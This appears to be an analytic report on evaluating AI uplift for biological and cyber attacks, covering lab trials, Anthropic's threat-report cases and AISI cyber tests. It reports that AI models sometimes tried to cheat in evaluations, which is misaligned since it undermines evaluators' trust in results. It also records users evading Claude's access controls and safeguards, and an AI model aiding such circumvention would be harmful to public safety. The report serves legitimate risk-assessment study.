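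Finding people for the trial was a bigger obstacle than money, since it took four people more than a year. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts now. It also wants companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good safeguards take months to develop.

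Repeating the trial with enough participants to find a modest effect would be expensive. If models raised the chance of completing all three core tasks by a factor of 1.42, researchers would need roughly 1,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial of about 150 people can still detect the large effects that would matter most, so Romero-Severson and colleagues go too far in arguing that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance and concentrate on recording what people do at each stage. But recording each stage is useful, because without the notebooks and transcripts, nobody would have known that so many people in the 2025 trial had started their bench work with the wrong plan.

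## How do evaluators check whether a feared route to harm is plausible?

They take a specific account of how a model might help an attacker and look for a point at which it would break down. A test score can't settle this. The developer of Beam, a new AI model, acknowledges in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the Virology Capabilities Test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". A plausibility check tries to bridge that gap with four questions:

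1. Does the model's output work?
2. Does it remove an obstacle that would really have stopped the person?
3. Could the person have got the same help elsewhere?
4. What obstacles remain?

In a harmless example, a beginner's cell cultures keep dying and a model suggests a cause. Evaluators can test the suggestion by having someone try it in a laboratory. SecureBio has run a check like this on its ABC-Bench tasks. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, an essay by Seth Donoughe and Ben Mueller of SecureBio, Mueller reports that a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following an AI-written protocol.

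The second question is harder, because evaluators need to know why people fail. If the beginner would have found the cause a day later without the model, the model saved a day. For the third, they might check whether a textbook or a supplier's helpline gives the same answer. The fourth covers everything else the project requires, including things unrelated to knowledge. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy lists the cultural prohibition on biological weapons as a separate obstacle.

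Evaluators have reason to dismiss a piece of help if it is useless or if anyone could find it in a library, but that doesn't clear the whole model. If the help passes all four questions, evaluators have found nothing that would stop the attacker, though they may have missed an obstacle.

### The arithmetic of a chain of steps

The remaining obstacles matter so much because an attack takes several steps, and failure at any of them can end it. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is the product of the separate chances:

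P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attack has six steps and an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of completing all six rises to 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Making each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the whole attack about 7.5 times as likely to succeed.

One step that the model doesn't help with can undo most of this:

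| Invented six-step attack | Without the model | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six steps rise from 50% to 70% | 1.6% | 11.8% | 7.5 |
| Five steps rise, and one stays at 50% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 5.4 |
| Five steps rise, and one stays at 1% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 5.4 |

The last two rows have the same ratio because the unaided step changes both columns by the same factor. But in the last row, the attack still fails more than 99% of the time. If the unaided step were impossible for this attacker, help with the other five steps would not make the attack any more likely to succeed.

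Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a model of this kind to examine who would be most likely to carry out a biological attack. They assumed that weak actors far outnumber powerful ones, and that power improves the chance of success at each step. In their model, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor when an attack takes many steps, but weaker actors quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits what anyone can achieve the most.

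Eliminating steps can shift most successes from strong actors to weak ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that weak actors have a 20% chance of completing each step while strong actors have a 90% chance. Strong actors would account for 89% of successes in a six-step chain. If technology eliminated three of the steps, weak actors would account for 92%. So an evaluator should worry more about a model that makes a step unnecessary than about one that makes the same step slightly easier.

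### Why the steps are rarely independent

The same person or group usually attempts every step, and somebody who is good at one is probably good at the others. If half of all attackers have a 90% chance at each of six steps and the other half have a 10% chance, the average chance per step is 50%. About 27% of attackers would then complete all six steps, compared with 1.6% if every attacker had a 50% chance at each step. Nearly everyone who got through the first five would belong to the skilled half, so their chance at the sixth would be about 90%.

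The writer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for failing to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have been passed. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and put his overall chance at 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who had passed the earlier stages was clearly stronger than Silver had thought, so the probabilities for the later stages should have been higher.

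Yudkowsky adds that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Twenty stages at 70% each give a total below 0.1%. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimates for a different question. Kaufman replied that they did take the earlier stages into account, and asked for more evidence on how well the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. That is reasonable, since multiplying the probabilities gives the right total if each one is right. But it is hard to judge an attacker's chance of overcoming a sixth serious obstacle on the assumption that they have already overcome five.

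Attackers can also retry a failed step. With three independent attempts at each step and a 50% chance of success per attempt, the chance of passing a step rises to 87.5%, and the chance of passing all six rises to 45%. Retrying helps only if they notice each failure, have enough materials left, and avoid detection in the meantime.

Attackers can also choose their route. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a 2008 review by the US National Research Council, criticised a government assessment built on event trees, which assign a probability to each event in a sequence. The review concluded that event trees alone can't model terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who choose actions that serve their goals. If one route had a 1% chance of success and another 10%, a well-informed attacker would take the second, so averaging the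 two would understate the danger.

These complications all raise the chance of success, but another lowers it. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that assessments neglect the work of fitting the stages together. A group might manage each stage and still fail because what it produced at one stage did not suit the next. Multiplying the separate chances would then overestimate the overall chance of success.

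Since the errors can go either way, it would be unwise to treat the product of six guesses as a forecast. The calculation is more useful for finding the step that most affects the answer. In biology, sceptics usually say this step is the hands-on work.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The sceptics' historical case comes largely from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on state weapons programmes. *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) argued that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success in the former American and Soviet programmes.

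According to the newer article, Soviet scientists who had designed an anthrax weapon sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work alongside them. Even then, adapting the process to the site took another three years. Achieving production took five years in all, and the result differed from the original.

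Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusion about tacit knowledge extends beyond beginners' lack of manual skill. Some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. Covert programmes struggle to build any of these because secrecy stops people learning from one another. A chatbot's instructions are still only words, and a beginner may be unable to tell when they are wrong.

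Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a non-state group whose biological attack failed. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* reports that the sect had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but nobody was harmed. Olvera attributes the failure to a series of misjudgements by people who lacked experience of this particular work. The sect did have some technical ability, since it later killed people with a chemical weapon.

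Aum's failure is good evidence that money and scientific degrees are not enough, but much weaker evidence about AI, because it fits two explanations. The members may have lacked skills that nobody could have put into words, or a competent adviser to tell them what they were getting wrong. Better models would change little in the first case but could change a lot in the second. A reader with laboratory experience also replied to Olvera that Aum was freakishly incompetent and that another group might not repeat its mistakes.

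In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that faith in the tacit knowledge barrier creates a false sense of security. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, they break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and argue that models could put guidance on each into words, after which the knowledge would no longer be tacit.

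Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb without scientific training, using information from the internet. Breivik had to choose between alternatives, solve unexpected problems and keep going after failures. They consider this work more complex than the laboratory techniques that scientists use with animal viruses.

Breivik's example shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn difficult practical work from written sources. But it is a single success, and we don't know how many similar people tried and gave up. Chemistry also differs from biology, where living material can die or become contaminated. And Breivik managed without a language model. If the internet was enough, the barrier was lower than sceptics think, but AI might also give little uplift on such a task.

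Brent and McKelvey also held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged their guidance on a biological task accurate. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The conversations provide evidence about the guidance's accuracy, but no novice tried to follow it, and Brent and McKelvey did not compare the results with those of people using other sources.

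SecureBio bases its reply to the sceptics on its own work with scientists. Donoughe, its departing director of AI, says the group has found that scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how hard it is to write down what they know. Donoughe infers that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, but calls its true extent an open empirical question. The essay gives no data. In it, Donoughe predicts that AI may soon do nearly all of scientists' cognitive work, which leaves out the physical work. Harvard's Belfer Center similarly argues that models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience.

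The 2025 laboratory trial is better evidence than any of these arguments. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports signs that models helped modestly with tasks involving tacit knowledge, and the later reanalysis traced many DNA assembly failures to bad plans. So the strong claim that written advice can't help with hands-on work looks doubtful. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claims about teams and organisations remain untested, because each participant worked on short, separate tasks in a laboratory someone else had equipped. Those claims also matter more for a large programme than for a lone attacker with a limited aim.

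Better laboratory robots, as well as better chatbots, could lower the barrier. Olvera reports that even the most sceptical biosecurity experts interviewed for the article expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. For now, specialists have to calibrate automated systems for each new kind of work, so a beginner could not use one without help.

### Did the threat models have any evidence behind them?

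*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed research on two threat models: a language model helping someone find information and plan an attack, and specialised biological AI tools helping someone design a harmful agent. It found the research on both speculative or methodologically immature, and concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk.

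Peppin and colleagues began their criticism of the first threat model with a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students used chatbots to explore how to cause a pandemic. The researchers who ran it warned that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet. Peppin and colleagues found three later studies that did make this comparison, by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, and describe all three as finding no significant increase in risk. This description is slightly too strong, because their own table lists the significance of Anthropic's "minor uplift" as unclear.

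Their more lasting point was that getting information is only an early step toward causing harm. They knew of no study that had measured how better access to information affected the later steps, and they cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They asked researchers to analyse the whole process, pay more attention to AI built for biology, and run realistic experiments with proper controls.

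Later studies have met some of these demands. Controlled studies had found no significant uplift until the trial by Zhang and colleagues did. Hong and colleagues ran the comparison in a physical laboratory, with an inconclusive result. Lee and colleagues tested general-purpose agents and found that they could begin to operate specialised biological software. This weakens the case for concentrating on AI built for biology, because non-specialists may come to use such AI through a general model.

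Nobody has published a study of the whole chain. The laboratory trial did not cover acquiring restricted materials, avoiding detection or anything after the laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues were right that these omissions prevent a firm estimate of risk. But a link is not necessarily strong just because nobody has measured it, and they also said it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI increases the danger.

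### Who does the checking?

Developers do much of this checking themselves and hire a few specialist groups for the rest. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, took part in three of the four early studies that Peppin and colleagues tabulated. Deloitte bought it in April 2024 and later graded Anthropic's planning trials. SecureBio says it works with every leading AI developer and all the major government AI agencies. Concentrating the work in a few groups builds experience, but if one of them misjudges which obstacle matters most, the mistake could affect several companies' results.

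Expert reviewers are most useful for finding fatal errors in plans that read well. A language model can describe a step that would fail as fluently as one that would work, so a reviewer's general impression of a plan is unreliable. Reviewers have to check whether each step would work as written, whether it produces what the next one requires, and whether the user would notice a failure. Graders in Anthropic's virology trial found fatal errors in even the best protocol. But reviewers who only read a plan are still predicting whether it would work, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that experts, too, have to validate AI-generated advice in the laboratory.

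Reviewers can also reject plans that would have worked. Suppose three reviewers read a workable plan, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding a fatal error in it. If one objection is enough to reject the plan, they will reject about 27% of workable plans. In a safety test, these mistakes can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Requiring all three to object would almost eliminate that mistake but would let more unworkable plans pass. If each reviewer has a 70% chance of spotting a real fatal error, all three would spot it only 34% of the time, so about two thirds of the unworkable plans would pass. These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which may not be true of people with the same training. Asking each reviewer to name the supposed error helps more than counting votes, because someone may then be able to test the disputed step with harmless materials.

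Reviewers also disagree, as Anthropic's chemistry experts did when they rated the same model. A reviewer who knows the public literature well may think a model adds little, while another may be impressed by how quickly it found the right answer. Donoughe says that scientists overestimate how much they agree on supposedly uncontroversial topics, so a panel of one or two people can give a false impression of consensus.

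Donoughe also raises a newer problem. When models outperform the best scientists, reviewers can no longer supply the correct answers and may dismiss an idea because they don't understand it. Experiments can settle some questions, but a new theory or research direction is much harder to check because its value may take years to become clear.

Outsiders can rarely repeat these checks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors, the technical obstacles they face and the safety assessments of AI models is kept confidential to prevent misuse. This evidence includes much of what an outsider would need to judge whether a model removes a real obstacle. Evaluators may therefore publish a verdict without naming the step that decided it.

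Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a list of the errors that ruined a plan would help someone fix them. But Ho and Berg found that developers also left out details that seem harmless, such as who had tested the model and how hard they had tried to bring out its abilities. Ho and Berg would trust outside evaluators more, but these often can't test the newest models before release, and some have published results without naming the models. A reader told only that unnamed experts judged a plan unworkable can't tell whether the experts found a fatal error or merely doubted that a beginner would succeed.

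## What can users' dual-use requests reveal about intent and uplift?

A scientist's requests to a model can show what the scientist is working on and what the model contributed, but they rarely show what the work is for. The most detailed public examples are in a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking and fraud, and five of its cases involve biological research. Anthropic describes the people in these cases as working scientists and withheld their names, institutions and countries.

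### The five cases

1. Scientists sought help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more harmful. They planned to do the work at a military research institute.
2. A researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan, analyse and write up work on how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease.
3. A scientist had Claude draft a grant application to study how poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences. The application proposed to confirm that a virus without one such defence becomes weaker.
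4. A researcher with state support built a catalogue of animal venoms and software for designing related molecules, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines.
5. A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national programme, mostly for stated medical purposes, and asked Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic says that these users got around controls meant to keep Claude out of regions it does not serve. It banned their accounts.

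### What did Anthropic claim?

Each case raises three separate questions: whether someone could misuse the research, whether the user meant harm, and whether Claude gave material help.

Anthropic argues that someone could misuse the research in all five cases, which is hard to dispute. The venom catalogue, for example, covered molecules that paralyse as well as ones that relieve pain. The research can also be dangerous even when nobody intends harm, and Anthropic mentions the risk of a laboratory accident in the bird flu case.

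Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know if the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". Anthropic did conclude that state actors of concern had links to significant dual-use research and often knew it was dual-use. Such knowledge is weak evidence of intent. In the venom case, Anthropic inferred it from the researchers' citations of articles on the dual-use nature of protein design, which a conscientious scientist would cite too.

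Claude helped more with some projects than others. Safeguards blocked the chikungunya grant application, but Claude later helped edit write-ups of the research. In the poxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Safeguards mostly didn't hinder the venom and toxin projects, because Anthropic had designed its biological filter to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

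Anthropic estimated the uplift only in the bird flu case, where it judged the help limited and "primarily clerical". That label may understate the help. It covers data analysis and study design, and the researcher also used Claude to interpret experiments and decide which ones mattered most, which is closer to a research assistant's work than a clerk's. But the models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic says can't do expert-level biology, so an experienced scientist plausibly gained little from them.

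None of the cases compares what the scientist did with what they would have done without Claude, so none measures uplift. The poxvirus draft presumably saved time, but its user might have written a better application unaided, and Anthropic does not report whether the application won funding. Some of these scientists could also use other companies' models, so losing Claude might not have hindered them much.

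The cases also provide no evidence about novices, because all five of Anthropic's cases involve trained scientists. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI's chief threat was making weapons more accessible to less-skilled actors and states. Anthropic thought its cases showed that state-linked researchers were determined to use its models, but not that an attack with Claude's help was close.

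### How much do the cues reveal?

Four main cues made the cases look worrying: the subject of the research, ties to the military or the state, hidden access, and vague descriptions.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who points out that the pathogens are endemic in parts of the world and threaten public health now, so studying them is "not suspicious on its own". Anthropic sees a risk in the same fact, because a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. That might attract an attacker, but natural outbreaks also give many scientists a legitimate reason to study the virus.

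Koblentz's point about endemic pathogens applies less to the stated aim of the chikungunya work. Many virologists study a virus without trying to make it more harmful, so that aim is more informative than the choice of virus. It is still far from enough to show intent, because legitimate researchers also do such work to prepare vaccines and treatments. Koblentz's point also doesn't cover venoms, which are not pathogens.

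Klein finds it concerning that a military institution was doing this kind of research. Koblentz replies that the American military also studies infectious diseases that could threaten its troops. Gounder adds that up to $2 billion could move from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to the Pentagon, which would increase the amount of ordinary disease research with military ties. A military tie probably makes a weapons purpose somewhat more likely. But a government hiding a weapons programme would have good reason to avoid visible military ties, as the Soviet Union did when it ran Biopreparat as a nominally civilian organisation.

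Anyone who wants to use Claude in a region that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location, whether they are designing a weapon or a painkiller. Among users from those regions, hidden access therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of weapons work. Koblentz accepts that it could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says it could also come from scientists wanting the most powerful tools for their research and careers. An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously made much the same point.

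The vague progress reports in the toxin case reveal more, because the researcher did not need to be vague to get access. The researcher seems to have been keeping details from the reports' readers, since Anthropic cites this case as an example of researchers inadvertently disclosing secrets to a model. But scientists may also hide details to protect a patent, keep ahead of rivals or follow security rules. Anthropic also left specific agents and techniques out of its own report.

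These cues are also correlated. A scientist at a state laboratory in a country without access to Claude will probably have official ties, a hidden location and confidentiality rules to follow. One ordinary job can therefore produce three warning signs, and counting them as independent evidence would overstate the case against the scientist.

In the venom case, Anthropic cites international compliance assessments that raise concerns about this class of toxins in the researcher's country, including the use of AI to turn them into weapons. This outside evidence raises the prior odds that a similar project there is meant for weapons, but it can't show whether this researcher was looking for anything other than a painkiller.

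### Why did experts disagree?

Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defense, and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, read the report before publication. Weber told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Monarez saw in it real-world support for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. But Koblentz thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme.

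Different starting estimates probably explain much of this. Weber takes it as fact that Russia, China and North Korea are developing prohibited biological weapons, which makes any state-linked virologist in those countries more likely to be involved in that work. Because Anthropic named no countries, readers can't tell whether that applies. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports in its summary of an April 2026 workshop a growing recognition of how uncertain knowledge of state programmes is, which is a reason to be less confident in any starting estimate, high or low.

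### Can an innocent appearance be suspicious?

Anthropic argues that openly malicious actors are often unsophisticated, because a skilled actor would hide their intent. It cites Biopreparat as a precedent, where most researchers did not know they were working towards weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the true purpose of their work only after promotion to an inner circle.

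Biopreparat hid Soviet bioweapons work behind civilian research, which shows that a weapons programme can make innocent-looking requests. Such requests therefore don't prove that a user is harmless, but they aren't a reason for suspicion either, because nearly all harmless scientists make them too.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 100,000 accounts belong to people working for weapons programmes. An openly alarming request comes from 200 of these accounts and from 99 of the 99,000 harmless ones. An account that sends such a request then has a 67% chance of belonging to someone working for a weapons programme. Among accounts that don't send one, 0.8% belong to such people, compared with 1% of all accounts.

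If weapons scientists never gave themselves away, their share among quiet accounts would stay at 1%. It could rise above 1% only if harmless scientists sent alarming requests more often than weapons scientists did. So anyone who becomes more suspicious after seeing an alarming request has to become at least slightly less suspicious when none appears, or they aren't learning from the requests.

Anthropic argues that requests which look beneficial individually can show clear warning signs in context. This is reasonable as long as context can also clear someone, and the chikungunya case leaves some doubt about whether it can. Later write-ups of the research emphasised functions that the modified virus had lost rather than gained. Weakening a virus is a common way to make a vaccine, so this emphasis might count in the researchers' favour, or they might have chosen words that sounded harmless.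 Anthropic doesn't say which explanation it believes.

Evidence from outside the conversations would help most. Koblentz would look at a researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and whether the country appears to have an active weapons programme. A group that had openly published similar work for years would be less worrying than one with no traceable history. Anthropic withheld names, which protects people who may be innocent but prevents outside scholars from making these checks. Governments may be able to, since Anthropic shared its findings from the chikungunya case with the authorities.

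American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion shows how badly analysts can misjudge a secretive government. Saddam Hussein's government worked hard to conceal its activities, according to the official commission's report on the failure (GPO). But the commission found that the intelligence agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" their pre-war judgements about Iraq's suspected weapons (Arms Control Association). Two CIA analysts lost their positions after questioning a defector's story about mobile biological laboratories, which turned out not to exist (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Iraq had no biological weapons programme to hide in 2003, unlike the Soviet Union, which had kept a huge one secret.

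Investigators may do better by finding the people who know what the work is for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that recruited people in Latin America for a fake research centre. The recruits apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI had evidence of the deception because the operators used ChatGPT, for example to create fake leaked documents. Anthropic reports no similar evidence from anyone directing the biological projects.

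### What the 30-day sweep can't show

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not say how many, but "most" implies no more than about 17, and dual-use potential alone does not show misuse.

The sweep cannot be used to calculate a rate of misuse because it provides neither the number of harmful projects nor the total number of projects they came from. Anthropic did not establish that any project was harmful, and it searched only institutions that already concerned it. It would also have missed projects it could not connect to a state institution, so the true number of harmful projects could be anywhere from zero to well above 17.

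The figure would be more useful alongside a matching search of American and European universities, which Anthropic did not publish. If a similar share of those universities' biology projects had notable dual-use potential, the figure would mostly reflect what biologists do everywhere.

The five case studies are even less suitable for estimating a rate, because Anthropic presents them as some of the "most notable and novel" activity it has found. Even if every scientist using Claude were harmless, with enough users a few would combine a worrying virus, a military employer and hidden access by coincidence. Similarly, most of the flagged accounts in the earlier false-alarm calculation were innocent.

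### How the news reported it

Anthropic wrote that the scientists had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Some outlets kept this uncertainty in their coverage. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explained that the company doesn't know whether anyone was trying to develop a deadly pathogen. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* also used the word "possible" in its full headline.

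Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) and Campbell's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (2026) left the uncertainty out of their headlines. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) went further by calling the scientists bad actors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic never claimed.

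Other mistakes came from mixing up parts of a 154-page report. The full headline of Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* ended with "Iran-linked cases", but those cases were about surveillance, malware and military reconnaissance. In CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips described all 35 research efforts as potentially concerning and quoted a line about attacks no longer requiring sophisticated attackers, which Anthropic had written about hacking. Even Gounder, who gives the sceptics the most space, wrote that the poxvirus researcher wanted viruses that could better evade immune defences, whereas Anthropic describes a project focused on weakening the viruses.

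Anthropic's wording contributed to some of this. Anthropic wrote in its introduction that "threat actors tried to use Claude for malicious activity", without excepting the biological cases, and its disclaimer about intent comes much later. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, followed the introduction closely and began with "bad actors" and "malicious activity". Anthropic also mentions the sweep right after a sentence about "potentially concerning activity", which makes CNN's mistake understandable.

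The word "blocked" in many headlines made the safeguards look more effective than they were. Claude wrote the entire poxvirus application, and the venom and toxin projects continued until Anthropic banned the accounts. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the service the scientists used was back within days of a ban.

### What have other developers disclosed?

Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that its own platform might have been misused for biological weapons. Gounder notes that no American law required Anthropic to publish such evidence. One of OpenAI's later threat reports, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026), dealt with propaganda, not biology.

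The nearest comparison comes from news reports. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of these requests concerned poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, employees thought even high school biology students could follow some of the guides.

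These users were much more open about the subject than Anthropic's scientists, but their purposes are still unclear, because a crime writer or a curious teenager might ask the same question. The accuracy of the answers doesn't measure uplift. Pearl suspects that reliable books are more dangerous than chatbots for now. Neither account includes a report of anyone trying to follow the instructions.

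OpenAI banned the users but, according to the Journal, did not tell the authorities. The company says it refers requests to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. If it followed that policy, it must have judged that these users posed no such danger, but it has not published the evidence needed to check that judgment.

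## How is ambiguous evidence read in cybersecurity?

Evaluators of cyber risk can answer some questions that remain open in biology, because they can often check automatically whether an attack worked in a test, and real attacks are common enough to count. They are still unsure whether a model would succeed against a well-defended target or whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

Attackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws in software, so it is hard to tell who benefits when a model can find them. When staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had several leading models look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform, every model found something worth fixing. AISI noted that the skills involved resembled those in its simulated attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that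 developers must therefore weigh the benefits to defenders.

A reviewer of a biological plan has to predict whether it would work, but a cyber test automatically checks whether the model retrieved a secret from the target computer. The check can't show how the model got the secret. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined sometimes tried to break the rules, so staff read the transcripts before publishing a score.

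### What the tests measure

Evaluators mostly use four kinds of test. Some involve exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenge | Use a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden "flag" | Long operations across many computers |
| Simulated network, or cyber range | Carry out a whole attack across linked computers | Usually, the people and software that would detect an intruder |
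| Exploit-building test | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | Finding the flaw |
| Flaw-finding test | Find unknown flaws in software | Whether anyone would exploit or repair them |

Capture-the-flag challenges began as contests for people. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* that the challenges are increasingly used to test AI because they offer controlled environments and objective criteria for success. AISI's easiest challenges are for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, and its hardest typically need more than ten years' experience. No model could complete the hardest challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

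AISI's main simulated network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in Mythos Preview's favour nearly one time in five, so these attempts alone don't show which is better. The Decoder reported that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the full simulation.

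These networks are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders or defensive tools, and is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

Another part of the design makes models look weaker, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI has also run tests with the developers' cyber filters switched off, so those results describe what a model can do but not what the public can get from it.

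A failure can be ambiguous too. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computers along the way, so the failure didn't show whether it could attack such equipment. The later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview then completed the six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so AISI could no longer measure its limit with this test.

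### What developers found in 2026

Some newer tests use real products. Irregular, a security company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any at the hardest level. The average success rate on a set of long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, but on tasks that Irregular calls "evasion" it rose only from 51% to 52%. If "evasion" means avoiding detection, the ability that matters most against an alert defender hardly improved.

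Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened ones. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, partly because it had broken through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in tests led by experts. The two findings may be compatible. One of Irregular's browser tests ran with an important protective layer disabled, while Astra got past that layer in OpenAI's test. The experts may also have drawn out more of the model's ability. But if they guided it, their result is weaker evidence for the "without human intervention" part of OpenAI's definition of Critical.

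OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra had memorised answers. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws, OpenAI built a new version from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra's score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorisation could explain the fall, but so could harder questions. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its whole lead. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which it can't have memorised from public records.

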